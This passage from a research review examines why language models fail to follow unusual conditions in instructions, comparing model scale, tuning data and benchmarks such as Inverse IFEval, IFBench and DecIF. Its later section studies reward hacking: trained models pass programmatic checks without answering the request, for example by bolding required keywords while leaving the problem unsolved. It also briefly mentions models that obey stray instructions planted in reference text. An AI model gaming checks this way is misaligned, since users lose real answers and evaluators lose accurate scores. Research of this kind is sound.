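Within both Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2, the larger model did better in all three formats. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model scores far below the 1-billion one on Roman numerals, but the two come from different releases. In Qwen2.5, the format stopped mattering much somewhere between 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Mistral improved from 8.4% to 45.4% on Roman numerals with no increase in size. The release made more difference than the size, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that scale makes defaults firmer.

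The preference for numbers does not come only from tuning. Lim and Lim compared five of the models with their untuned versions, with and without worked examples in the prompt. Tuning raised the average score in nine of the ten comparisons but narrowed the spread between formats in only five.

### Why newer models do better at reversals

In 2022, Jang and colleagues found that larger GPT-3 models were worse at giving incorrect answers to grade-school science questions when asked to. In 2026, Farajidizaji and Raina asked the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for incorrect answers to a harder set of questions, and it gave the correct answer only 0.5% of the time. The claim that learned answers override the request at any size is therefore wrong for this kind of request.

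Size cannot be the main reason for the change, because the Qwen3.5 model has less than a sixth of the parameters of the largest GPT-3. The 4-billion-parameter version also reversed sentiment labels most of the time, whereas FLAN-T5 with 11 billion parameters and OPT-IML with 30 billion did worse than chance on Li and colleagues' flipped labels. That comparison is rough, since the older score averages nine datasets and several label sets. But something in the newer training must have raised R relative to D, and the symbol-tuning result makes the tuning data a good candidate. Nobody has isolated the effect of tuning data in Qwen3.5, whose pretraining also changed.

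The new tests also cover the easier part of the old ones. GPT-4 could already swap sentiment labels in 2023, and one of the Qwen3.5 datasets, FinancialPhraseBank, is among the nine that Li and colleagues used. Farajidizaji and Raina did not test inference tasks such as SICK, on which GPT-4 lost 99 points. They also did not test redefined symbols or altered quotations. Success on film reviews is weak evidence of how models would do on these other tasks.

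Other tests from 2026 do find larger models doing worse, but mostly for different reasons:

- *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) places stray instructions in a reference text that the model should treat only as material. With written reasoning off, larger Qwen3 models were worse at ignoring them. This is an excess of obedience, not a default answer beating the request.
- *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 benchmark problems on which small models averaged 66.1% and large ones 41.5%. It selected the problems because larger models did worse on them, which exaggerates the gap, and the remedy in its title suggests that long answers were the trouble.
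- Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, compared models that answer questions about images. A larger model did clearly worse than a smaller relative in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. Most of the affected curves went up and down instead of falling steadily, and the questions were ordinary ones with no reversed instructions.

The study closest to the original argument is *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation* (2026). It uses software diagrams whose arrows contradict what a model would expect, so the model has to report what the picture shows rather than what is usual. Accuracy in the Qwen3 family rose from 22% at 2 billion parameters to 80% at 32 billion. In the InternVL3.5 family, the smallest model did best. But the 4-billion and 8-billion versions could not read arrows reliably even in ordinary diagrams, so their low scores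 do not show that learned expectations overrode what was in the picture.

On a harder version of the diagrams, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model dropped to 32%, below the 2-billion-parameter model's 35%. This resembles GPT-4's results, where a large model overrode its default on sentiment but fell back on it on inference, the harder task.

The strong-default view is therefore still plausible only in a narrower form. Larger models seem to have firmer defaults, and on some tasks these still override a clear instruction. But on most of the direct reversals that researchers have repeated with newer models, R has grown faster than D. The view could still be right for the inference and redefinition tasks, and running both on all five sizes of Qwen3.5, with and without a few solved examples, would be an easy way to test this.

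## The case that tuning data teach formats and habits

Tuning data may explain why some newer models reverse labels better than larger, older ones. On this view, a model learns whatever helps it match the answers in its tuning examples, and reading the instruction closely rarely helps.

In one version of this view, tuning mainly teaches the form of an answer, for example that a question about a hotel review gets a one-word reply. In the other, tuning teaches annotators' conventions, such as giving true labels, spelling words correctly and putting advice in lists.

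### Prompts that describe the wrong task

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, gave models pairs of sentences and tested whether they could tell if the first implied the second. Some prompts asked that question, while others asked about something else or contained only an irrelevant remark, such as a tip about making stock from bonito flakes.

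Most models, including the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, did about as well with some of the wrong or irrelevant prompts as with proper ones. T0++, an 11-billion-parameter T5 model tuned on academic tasks, scored 78% with the prompt "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with a proper instruction. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that followed this prompt would have scored only 52.7%. T0++ did not ignore its prompts altogether, though. Without worked examples, it was the only model whose scores with proper prompts differed significantly from its scores with every other kind.

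A model's good score with an irrelevant prompt is weak evidence of a problem, because people also score well with such prompts. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) gave similar prompts to people. When a complaint about English inflections replaced the instruction, people scored 79% on the inference task, and FLAN-T5 and T0++ both scored 83%.

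People and models responded differently when the prompt clearly asked a question other than inference. The team chose sentence pairs for which the two questions had opposite answers. When the prompt asked whether the sentences meant the same thing, people scored 0% on inference, which means they all answered the question they were asked. FLAN-T5 scored 60% and T0++ scored 100%. GPT-4 also scored 100% on this prompt, although it behaved more like people than the other models did across all the misleading prompts. Each misleading prompt had only five sentence pairs, so the scores for a single prompt are rough.

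FLAN-T5's habit of treating two sentences as an inference problem could have come from the inference tasks in its tuning data. T0++ had the same habit, but its tuning data excluded inference tasks, so in T0++ the habit must have come from other tasks or from pretraining.

### Tuning with the definitions removed

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tested the tuning data more directly by removing most of the instructions from the training prompts and measuring how much worse the model became. They used T5-large (770 million parameters) and Super-Natural Instructions, which has 756 training tasks and 119 test tasks. Every task has a written definition, and each prompt also included two worked examples.

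In one task, the model reads a story with two possible middle sentences and answers 1 or 2 to indicate which one makes the story incoherent. Kung and Peng reduced the task's definition to "Label: 1. Label: 2.", which leaves out the unusual request to pick the worse sentence. For tasks with open-ended answers, they removed the definition entirely.

Each model was tested with the kind of definition it was trained on. Models trained on stripped definitions did almost as well as those trained on full ones, whether they had 10 training items per task or 800. In a check using a different dataset, the 3-billion-parameter T0 scored 60.7 with stripped prompts and 61.9 with full ones.

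In a separate experiment, Kung and Peng replaced the single worked example in the training prompts with one that had the right format but a wrong answer. With up to 50 training items per task, this made almost no difference. With 200, the models trained on correct examples did slightly better. Wrong examples in the test prompts did lower scores, mostly on analogies such as "soda : can. water : ?", so the models were using the examples they saw at test time.

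To find out where the gains from tuning came from, Kung and Peng compared the tuned model with a program that picks one of the permitted labels at random. These are the results on classification tasks:

| System | Answers that were a permitted label | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| T5-large, untuned | 27% | 12.8% |
| T5-large, tuned on one item per task | 97% | 43% |
| Random choice of a permitted label | 100% | 42.6% |

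After tuning on one item per task, the model was no better than the random program. When the untuned model wrote a permitted label, it was right about 47% of the time (12.8 / 27), compared with 44% for the tuned model (43 / 97). This suggests that the model learned which words to write from the first few hundred examples, but not how to choose between them. The comparison is rough, because the untuned model may have written a permitted label mainly on easier items. With 200 items per task, the tuned model reached 52%, so it learned something besides the format from further training.

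Format errors can also hide a model's ability. T0 scored 34.0% on these tasks, which is worse than guessing, because about a third of its answers were not permitted labels. When Kung and Peng restricted its output to the permitted labels, it scored 51.3%.

### Evidence that models do read definitions

One result in the same paper points the other way, because it shows a model using the task definition. Alpaca is a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, tuned on about 52,000 varied instructions instead of a fixed set of academic tasks. When Kung and Peng removed the definition and left one worked example, Alpaca's score for overlap with the reference answers on open-ended tasks fell from 44.4 to 34.8.

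On classification tasks, Alpaca's accuracy fell only from 45.1% to 41.7%, but even the higher score was barely above the 42.6% expected from random guessing, so there was little room for a larger drop.

The Alpaca and T5 tests differ, so they don't establish that Alpaca's varied data taught it to read instructions and the academic data did not. Alpaca lost the definition only at test time, whereas the T5 models either had definitions in both training and testing or never had them. Kung and Peng did not report how a T5 model trained on full definitions performs when tested without them. Its performance might have dropped as much as Alpaca's did.

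The T5 experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. A model can reach nearly the same score without using the definitions, probably because the worked examples often show what the task is. If two examples in a prompt label glowing hotel reviews "negative", the model can infer that the labels are reversed without an instruction. A model trained on such prompts gains little from using the definition, but may still learn to use it.

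The experiments also stop at 7 billion parameters and do not include training on human feedback. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) tested models with up to 72 billion parameters. They garbled the instructions in the tuning data by deleting, shuffling, replacing or misspelling words. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored 78.6% on MMLU after training only on garbled instructions and 78.1% after training on intact ones.

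That looks like the same result at a much larger size, but MMLU is a poor test for this purpose. The untuned model already scored 75.8%, and the benchmark does not test unusual conditions.

### Conventions that become habits

The second version of the view is that models learn conventions from the responses in tuning data. Most annotators try to write good responses, so the data contain few deliberate spelling mistakes or wrong answers. *Inverse IFEval* uses the term "cognitive inertia" for a model's tendency to keep to these conventions even when a user asks it not to.

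The researchers, from ByteDance and several Chinese universities, listed common conventions in tuning data and turned each one around. Experts wrote the first questions, language models generated more, and experts reviewed them. The final test has 1,012 items, half in English and half in Chinese, of eight kinds:

| Kind of request | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed question | 90 | A multiple-choice sum whose answer, 1,520, is not among the options |
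| Deliberate mistakes | 86 | Three sentences with one, two and three typos |
| Code without comments | 198 | A database command with no comments or surrounding text |
| Unusual formatting | 82 | Ten pieces of fitness advice without a list or paragraph breaks |
| Wrong answers | 186 | Ten easy questions, of which the model must get only five right |
| Familiar puzzle with a new question | 154 | Two runners with different speeds finish a 400-metre path. How far did each run? |
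| Request that changes midway | 108 | A series of questions that the user withdraws, then one to answer |
| False source text | 108 | Who wrote *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, according to a passage that credits H.G. Wells? |

About a quarter of the items do not really test whether a model ignores a condition. In the flawed questions, the user never asks the model to check the options. For example, Claude Opus 4 calculated that an empty cup weighed 75 grams, noticed that this was not an option, and chose 45 grams, which is a bad answer but breaks no stated condition. The puzzles with a new question mostly test careful reading.

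Language models judge the responses. The first judge agreed with human experts 88% of the time. The researchers raised agreement to 98% by choosing a separate judge model for each kind of request, changing what information the judge received, and adding scoring examples to its prompt. They seem to have chosen the judges using the same answers on which they measured the 98%, so the figure may be slightly too high.

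These are some of the English scores in per cent. "Thinking" models reason in writing before they answer, and the "Instruct" models answer directly:

| Kind of request | o3-high | Qwen3-235B Thinking | Qwen3-235B Instruct | Qwen3-30B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight kinds | 75.7 | 54.2 | 40.3 | 30.4 |
| Flawed question | 56.7 | 5.9 | 34.8 | 27.0 |
| Deliberate mistakes | 88.4 | 56.6 | 35.7 | 14.0 |
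| Wrong answers | 78.9 | 58.4 | 21.9 | 14.3 |
| Familiar puzzle with a new question | 70.6 | 40.3 | 46.8 | 38.1 |
| Request that changes midway | 84.6 | 64.8 | 59.3 | 39.5 |
| False source text | 82.1 | 68.5 | 51.9 | 45.7 |

The table omits two categories, code without comments and unusual formatting, because the paper appears to have swapped their labels somewhere. Its overall scores come out right only if the code column covers 41 English items and the formatting column covers 99, but its item counts list 99 for code and 41 for formatting. Under either labeling, Qwen3-235B Instruct scored 85.4% on one category and 21.7% on the other. Both requests go against a convention, so some conventions are evidently much easier to override than others.

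OpenAI's o3-high had the best overall English score, but its leads over o3-mini (74.7%) and GPT-5 (73.7%) were too small to be reliable with only 506 items. The ranking also changed a lot with the kind of request. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had the highest score on flawed questions (65.9%) but scored only 32.6% on requests for deliberately wrong answers, where o3-mini scored 93.9%.

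Performance on ordinary instruction following did not predict these results well. Qwen3-235B Instruct ranked 5th on IFEval but 13th or 15th on the new test (the paper gives both figures).

In some failures, the model clearly gives its default answer. When told to get only one of five easy questions right, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 answered all five correctly. Other failures look more like inability, because the model responds to the instruction but does not carry it out exactly. When asked for one, two and three typos in successive sentences, Claude Opus 4 put four in the last sentence and, by the researchers' count, missed the required numbers.

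The researchers also let five models answer each item 32 times and counted the best attempt. Four of the five scored near or above 90%. This shows that most of the requests were within the models' ability, but not that the models are reliable, because a model that complied on only 7% of its attempts would pass 90% of items this way.

Newer models do somewhat better. ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) reports 80.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 75.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 80.3% for Seed1.8. ByteDance also built the test and may have trained Seed1.8 on similar requests. The card's scores are not directly comparable with those in the original paper, since GPT-5 scored 78.9% in the card and about 75% across both languages in the paper.

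### Thinking and non-thinking models

Models that reasoned before answering generally did better on *Inverse IFEval*. Qwen3-235B scored 54.2% in its Thinking version and 40.3% in its Instruct version. The gap was larger in Chinese, where the scores were 70.6% and 43.3%. The researchers suggest that reasoning lets a model plan for the unusual condition, draft an answer and catch violations before replying.

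The two Qwen3 versions are separate releases, though, so their training may differ in other ways. Doubao-Seed-1.6 is a better comparison because the same model can run with reasoning on or off, and it also did better with reasoning on. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) uses the same design to test Qwen3 models on the ordinary IFEval.

The Thinking version was not better at everything. In English, Qwen3-235B Thinking scored about 6 points below the Instruct version on two kinds of request, one of them the familiar puzzles. The gap was much larger on flawed questions (5.9% against 34.8%). The smaller Qwen3-30B Thinking also did worse than its Instruct version on flawed questions (11.1% against 27.0%). Reasoning training uses many problems with a correct final answer, which may teach a model to pick an option even when none is right. If so, this is another habit from the training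 data, but nobody has tested that explanation here.

### Whether the tuning data are the cause

*Inverse IFEval* shows that models fail on requests that its researchers believe are rare in tuning data. The researchers base this belief on their annotation experience and a review of widely used datasets. They did not count such requests in the tested models' tuning data or change any model's data to see whether its score changed.

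Pretraining could produce some of the same habits. Most published text is spelled correctly, and far more web pages give the right capital of Japan than a wrong one. A model might therefore still give correct answers when told to give wrong ones, even if its tuning data were neutral.

Model size also predicts part of the pattern. Qwen3-235B beat Qwen3-30B by 10 points in the Instruct versions and by 5 in the Thinking versions. But GPT-OSS-120B scored 64.6%, 10 points more than the larger Qwen3-235B Thinking, so size does not explain the differences between developers.

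Comparing the same model in English and Chinese comes closer to isolating the effect of data, because its size and design stay the same and the test items are translations of each other. When asked for deliberately wrong answers, Qwen3-235B Thinking scored 58.4% in English and 94.6% in Chinese. A lack of capacity cannot explain a gap that large. The researchers attribute the model's better Chinese results to its Chinese developer, presumably because of the training data. Yet the Instruct version, from the same developer, scored 21.9% in English and 20.4% in Chinese, so Chinese data alone did not teach models to give wrong answers on request.

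Another weakness of *Inverse IFEval* is that it assumes all models have the same habits. *ReFormBench* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) first measured each model's habits by giving it a question with no formatting instructions and recording which of 66 features, such as headings or bullet points, its answer had. A ban on bullet points counts as a correction only if the model used them in that first answer, because otherwise it can obey the ban by writing as usual.

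The team then gave ten models 5,000 instructions, each with three formatting conditions. For each question, a model got credit for correcting a habit only if it did so in every instruction that called for that correction. Kimi K3 did best, correcting 80.2% of single habits and 50.0% of sets of three. Averaged over single habits, pairs and sets of three, the models' rates ranged from 34.0% to 64.7%. These rates are lower than a user would normally see, because the team discarded the easiest instructions and a model lost credit for a correction if it failed even once.

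The distinction also affects which model scores higher. DeepSeek-V4-Pro met all three conditions slightly more often than Qwen3.6-27B (66.4% vs. 65.5%), but Qwen3.6-27B was better at correcting its own habits (47.8% vs. 44.8%).

*ReFormBench* shows that the habits exist and that current models often return to them after a clear instruction, but it cannot show where the habits came from. A model might use bullet points because annotators wrote them, because raters preferred answers with them, or because they are common on the web. To separate these causes, researchers have to start from the same pretrained model and change what it learns afterwards.

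## Experiments that change the tuning data

If tuning data explain why models ignore conditions in a request, then tuning the same pretrained model on different examples should change how often it complies. Several teams have tested this and found that the data make a large difference for conditions that a program can check, but few of the experiments cover requests that go against a model's default answer.

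### More tasks, more examples or a larger model

In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of how tuning data and model size affect performance on unseen tasks. They collected 1,616 tasks of 76 types, with definitions averaging 57 words and usually a few examples of correct and incorrect outputs. They held out 12 types, tuned T5 on the rest, and varied the number of training tasks, the number of examples per task and model size. Of the three, they identify the variety of tasks and model size as important for performance on the held-out tasks.

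On the held-out English tasks, their tuned T5 with 11 billion parameters scored 9.9 points higher than InstructGPT with 175 billion. The score measures how much wording an output shares with a reference answer, so it favours answers in the dataset's style. T5 had been trained on that style, which may explain part of its lead. Kung and Peng later got almost the same scores on this dataset after removing most of the definitions. The gain from training on more tasks therefore does not necessarily come from following the instructions more closely.

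### The same model tuned on different examples

Hui, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DecIF*, compared datasets more directly. They tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on each of several datasets and tested it on IFEval and on FollowBench, which adds conditions step by step and uses a language model as the judge. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Tuning data | Examples | IFEval (strict, all conditions) | FollowBench |
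|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 10,000 | 39.0 | 40.5 |
| Evol-Instruct | 10,000 | 39.4 | 29.8 |
| Condor | 20,000 | 55.6 | 48.1 |
| UltraIF | 181,000 | 64.1 | 53.5 |
| Tülu 3, instruction-following part | 30,000 | 68.6 | 49.5 |
| DecIF | 10,000 | 71.0 | 48.3 |
| DecIF | 30,000 | 71.7 | 49.3 |

The IFEval scores span more than 30 points, although the models in every row have the same architecture, size and pretraining. The number of examples doesn't explain the ranking, since the model tuned on 10,000 DecIF examples scored higher than the one tuned on 181,000 UltraIF examples.

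To make the DecIF data, a 70-billion-parameter chat model generates a detailed scenario, adds conditions from a fixed pool and writes a response. It then turns the instruction into yes-or-no questions and keeps the response only if every answer is yes. Training on data without this filter lowered the average of IFEval's four scores from 75.8% to 72.1%, so most of the benefit remained even with responses that the filter would have removed.

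DecIF's advantage mostly disappears on FollowBench. Its 10,000 examples did about as well as Condor's 20,000, and UltraIF did best. Some of the gain is probably specific to the kinds of condition in IFEval. The datasets also differ in who or what wrote the responses, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the conditions.

*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* tests five ways of choosing the best 10% of two general-purpose datasets, using Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Models tuned on the selected subsets scored higher than models tuned on the full data on most benchmarks of knowledge and answer quality, but on IFEval the full data gave better results in all four combinations of model and dataset. With the Alpaca-GPT4 data, Llama averaged 48.8% after training on the full set and between 34.1% and 42.4% after training on a subset. With the WizardLM data, the best subset came within two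 points of the full set.

The paper concludes that instruction following depends more on having enough data than on picking the best examples. However, every model made three passes over its data, so the models trained on subsets also had about a tenth as many updates, which could also explain the result. The DecIF results suggest that what the examples contain matters more than how many there are. The same base model averaged about 53% across the same four scores when trained on the full WizardLM set (70,000 examples before filtering), compared with 75.8% when trained on 10,000 DecIF examples. The two teams used different training settings, but those alone are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 points.

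### Turning a program's check into a reward

In the experiments so far, the model learned by imitating responses. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which needs only prompts and checking programs:

1. The team takes an ordinary request and adds one or more conditions, using a list of conflicts to avoid contradictory combinations.
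2. The model writes 16 responses.
3. A program checks each condition and calculates the reward, Σ rᵢ · mᵢ · wᵢ. Here rᵢ is the result of the check on condition i, and mᵢ and wᵢ set how much that condition counts.
4. The training algorithm, GRPO, makes responses that scored above the average for their prompt more likely and the others less likely.

If each condition is worth one point, a response that meets two out of three earns a reward of 2. The reward doesn't depend on whether the response does the task. The algorithm only compares the 16 responses to a prompt with each other, so the model learns nothing from that prompt if they all earn the same reward.

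To find out whether this training carries over to new conditions, the team built IFBench. Its 300 prompts use types of condition that are not in IFEval, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. They wrote another 29 types for training and kept the two sets separate. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter version of the chat model Tülu 3 on these 29 types and the ones in IFEval. These are the pass rates in per cent:

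| Conditions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **IFEval, overall** | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| Letter case | 82.9 | 92.0 |
| Format | 94.2 | 99.2 |
| Keywords | 79.3 | 95.4 |
| Length | 68.6 | 89.3 |
| **IFBench, overall** | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| Counting | 45.3 | 53.1 |
| Format | 35.2 | 64.3 |
| Words | 7.0 | 48.1 |
| Sentences | 13.3 | 36.7 |

The 19-point gain on IFBench shows that training on some conditions also helps a model meet conditions it was not trained on. The trained model still failed more than half the time on these.

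Pyatkin and colleagues also found that leading models of the time, including Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B, scored below 50% on IFBench, although many models scored above 80% on IFEval. They conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval's small set of conditions. Overfitting probably explains part of the gap, but they also chose difficult conditions for IFBench on purpose, so part of the gap reflects difficulty. The gap has since narrowed, as the scores of the larger Qwen3.5 models show.

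### Which conditions the training has to cover

Another of their experiments better separates unfamiliarity from difficulty, because it changes only the numbers in the conditions and keeps the types the same. For a limit on the number of sentences, for example, the training prompts used limits between 20 and 40 and the test used limits between 1 and 20. The model did worse than one trained on the test's own range. A model trained on a wider range that included the test values did as well as the one trained on the test's range, and often better. Some of what a model learns about a condition therefore depends on the values it was trained on.

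The team also left out one category of condition at a time. The IFEval score dropped the most without the length or keyword conditions, but stayed at about 89.7% without the letter-case or format conditions.

The model may have had less left to learn about letter case and format, since it already passed 83% of letter-case checks and 94% of format checks before this training. Full training raised its pass rate by only 9 points on letter case and 5 on format, compared with 21 on length and 16 on keywords. This explanation is simpler than supposing that models pick up letter case and format from practice on other conditions. The ablation doesn't show how well practice transfers from one category to another, because it reports the score for the whole of IFEval, not for the missing category.

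A dataset's effect on compliance also depends partly on the training method. When the same version of Tülu 3 was trained with the same prompts and checks, it scored 79.7% on IFEval after preference tuning and 89.7% after reinforcement learning. On IFBench the difference was small, with scores of 29.3% and 30.6% respectively.

*IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, July 2026) tests conditions that apply to only part of a response, such as a 60-character limit on a headline inside a JSON object. It has 600 prompts and 35 types of condition. Across seven models, exact character length was the hardest type, with a pass rate of 53.5%, compared with 67.3% for exact word count. Mao and Chen suggest that models get less training on character counts because IFEval has a program for checking word counts but none for exact character length.

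That is plausible, but they did not train a model on character counts to see whether it improved. Character counts may be harder anyway, because a model processes tokens that often contain several characters. Coverage by IFEval also doesn't guarantee success. IFEval has a checker for the third-hardest type, which fixes the first word of a particular paragraph, but the models passed it only 73.2% of the time. Not every model is weak at character counts, since GPT-5.5 met 90.1% of the character-length conditions.

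Mao and Chen similarly suggest that models often fail nested conditions because the prompts used in instruction tuning mostly contain flat lists of conditions. GPT-5.5 met every condition on 86.7% of prompts without nesting, 49.3% of those with one level and 35.3% of those with three. The scoring accounts for some of the drop, however, because a model that leaves out a section also fails every condition inside it.

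### Whether models learn to satisfy the checker

Training a model on checks may teach it to pass them instead of doing what the user wants, which is a form of reward hacking. In an extreme example from Pyatkin and colleagues, a prompt asks what discount would maximise a flower shop's profit, but also demands at least 972 words, several unrelated keywords and six highlighted passages. Their trained model repeatedly wrote the keywords in bold and never solved the problem. Tülu's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, also fell from 33.5 to 21.3 after the training.

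In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (October 2026), Yoon, Seo and colleagues trained Tülu 3 8B and two sizes of Qwen3 on about 95,000 of the training prompts released with IFBench. They trained each size of Qwen3 both with and without written reasoning. Averaged over these five set-ups, the IFBench pass rate rose from 27.0% to 44.9%. However, GPT-5.6 Sol's average rating of how well the responses answered the underlying request fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10.

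Released models behave this way too. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a full explanation, which the judges rated 9.33. When the same request also required the response to contain exactly five numbers, the model wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4." This passed the check, but the judges rated it 2.00.

Some loss of quality is reasonable when a condition is awkward to meet. A recipe in which no word may appear twice will be a worse recipe, even if the model follows the condition perfectly. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model had passed the check both before and after training, so training had not improved compliance on those prompts. Yoon and colleagues also ran three broader tests in which a judge model assessed the task along with the conditions. The trained models beat the originals in only 14 of 45 comparisons.

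A short formula shows what the reward leaves out. If x is the request, c the conditions and y the response, then

log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | x, y) + log p(y | x) − log p(c | x).

The check stands in for the first term on the right, which is how well the response meets the conditions. The reward ignores the second term, which is how likely the response would be given the request alone. The last term is the same for every response.

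Simply rewarding the second term doesn't work, because repetitive text is also very likely. When the team tried this on Qwen3-1.7B, the average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and the quality rating dropped from 4.0 to 1.9. Their solution, CALIF, gives a small bonus only if the response's likelihood lies between two reference values. These values come from two responses the original model wrote to the same request, one with the conditions and one without.

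With CALIF, the average IFBench pass rate was 34.6% and the quality rating was 4.6, slightly higher than before training. The models also beat the originals in 40 of the 45 broader comparisons. But only about 43% of the original gain on IFBench remained. Pyatkin and colleagues got a similar result when they added a reward for general quality. Tülu's AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but its IFBench score was only 30. Training data can therefore improve compliance without ruining the answers, though by much less than the scores from check-only training suggest.

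### How data for one task affect another

In *A Helps B While B Hurts A* (September 2026), Siboni and Rostami studied what happens when tasks compete for space in a training set. They generated eight kinds of question from neuroscience papers, including definitions, multi-step questions, and critiques of a study's methods. In each main run, they tuned a model on 6,000 examples from some of these kinds and tested it on a kind they had left out.

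The effect of one kind of question on another depended on which of the two the model was trained on. On Qwen3-32B, training on definitions in place of an average kind of question raised accuracy on multi-step questions by 5.3 points, but training on multi-step questions instead lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.2 points. Critiques caused the largest drop, lowering accuracy on multi-step questions by 9.7 points. A model trained on an equal mix of the seven other kinds got 22% of the multi-step questions right, and one trained without critiques and two more of those kinds got 34%.

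*Super-NaturalInstructions* found that a greater variety of tasks helps. But Siboni and Rostami point out that when adding tasks improves accuracy, this shows only that the average added task helps, and that a particular task may still do harm. In their data, which kinds of question were in the mixture explained 77% of the variation in accuracy on Qwen3-32B, while the number of kinds explained 11%.

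They measured accuracy, not compliance with conditions. For open questions, they counted an answer as correct if it was similar enough to one written by GPT-5-mini, so the answer's form could affect the result. When they looked only at single-sentence answers, the two largest effects remained, but two others vanished or reversed. At least some of the transfer between tasks may therefore be transfer of answer format.

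### Losing compliance through later tuning

Users often take a finished chat model and tune it further for a specialised job. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared 19 such models with the models they came from. These are averages in per cent:

| Later tuning | What the test measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (8 models) | Correct answers on MathIF | 40.6 | 65.0 |
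| Mathematics | "Hard" instruction-following score on MathIF | 50.1 | 21.3 |
| Mathematics | IFEval | 71.3 | 52.7 |
| Coding (8 models) | IFEval | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| Nutrition estimates (3 models) | Replying in the user's language | 77.3 | 1.9 |

MathIF combines math problems with conditions on the response. In one case, the tuned model solved a polynomial problem but used a capital R when the prompt allowed only lowercase letters.

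The nutrition models are the clearest case of a new default answer. The team had tuned them on English descriptions of meals, and one responded to "Hello, world!" with an amount of carbohydrate. The mathematics results are harder to interpret, because letter case may be difficult to track during a long solution. Tang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by giving the tuned model's answer to the original model, which then wrote the final response. This raised the hard score to 45.8% and kept 64.0% of the answers correct. The workaround is useful, but it relies on the original model's ability to comply, so it doesn't show whether the tuned model still has that ability.

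*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training* (Reynolds, 2025) found an even larger loss in the 250-million-parameter FLAN-T5-base. Reynolds tuned the model on about 393,000 simple equations, and its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 16.5% on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Most of the drop came in the first 1,000 training steps.

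Guessing among the three labels would score about 33%, so forgetting how to do inference would not by itself explain a score of 16.5%. The model must have either systematically chosen the wrong label or often written something that wasn't a label. After so many equations, it may well have been answering with numbers. Reynolds does not report the wrong outputs, but one could check by comparing the model's scores for just the three labels, much as Kung and Peng did with T0.

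It is also unclear whether this shows a loss of the ability to follow instructions, because the test prompts contained no instruction. Each had the dataset's name, "mnli", followed by the two sentences. The model had to recognise the task from that format, and the new training may have made it unable to do so.

Mixing in inference examples prevented the loss. When they made up 6.2% of the training data, inference accuracy was 83.8% and equation accuracy was 11.7%, close to the 12.0% from training on equations alone. However, 6.2% is about 26,000 inference examples per pass through the equations. These examples also came from the same dataset as the test, and the model ended up slightly better at inference than it was at the start. The experiment therefore shows that a model can keep a skill if its training continues to include it, but not that a few inference examples would protect its ability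 to follow other instructions. Reynolds also ran each experiment only once.

### Data and size in the same experiment

Comparing the data and scale explanations requires varying both in the same experiment. Siboni and Rostami did this with five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. The effect of the data on accuracy on these tasks did not depend much on model size. The same tasks tended to help or harm at every size, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.92 between the largest model and the others. Mixtures chosen using the largest model's results beat an equal mix in 11 of 12 tests on the smaller models, by 4.4 points on average.

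Yoon and colleagues' results suggest that size may matter more for compliance. They applied the same check-only training to two sizes of Qwen3 and tested both on the complex instructions in AdvancedIF. Without written reasoning, the share of responses meeting every criterion fell from 18.1% to 12.4% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but only from 30.9% to 29.0% for the 4-billion one. With reasoning, the smaller model hardly changed and the larger one improved from 41.1% to 44.6%. Training with a flawed reward seems to have worked better for the larger model, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

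*LIFT* (2026) has a more suitable design. It trains models on four mixtures: structured conditions, flat conditions like those in IFEval, both together, and both with IFBench-style conditions added. Two of the models are Qwen2.5 at 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, so readers can compare each mixture's effect across sizes within one family. The third, Qwen3-32B, is less useful for comparing sizes because it is newer and reasons before answering. *DynamixSFT* (2025) also tests data mixtures on Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, but the two models come from different releases, and IFEval is only one of its ten benchmarks.

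None of these four studies focuses on whether a model will give up a default answer, such as the true label of a hotel review. The symbol-tuning experiments, which trained models on arbitrary labels, come closer and are good evidence that tuning data can weaken a default without a larger model. But those models inferred the reversal from labelled examples in the prompt, and a user who asks for the opposite label gives them no examples.

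## Many conditions at once

The request to reverse a hotel review's label has one unusual condition, but instructions in commercial use often have a dozen or more. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 707 instructions built from the prompts of 50 real applications in which a model acts as an agent, meaning it uses software tools to carry out a task. The instructions averaged 1,723 words and 11.9 conditions. No model tested met every condition in more than 27.2% of the instructions.

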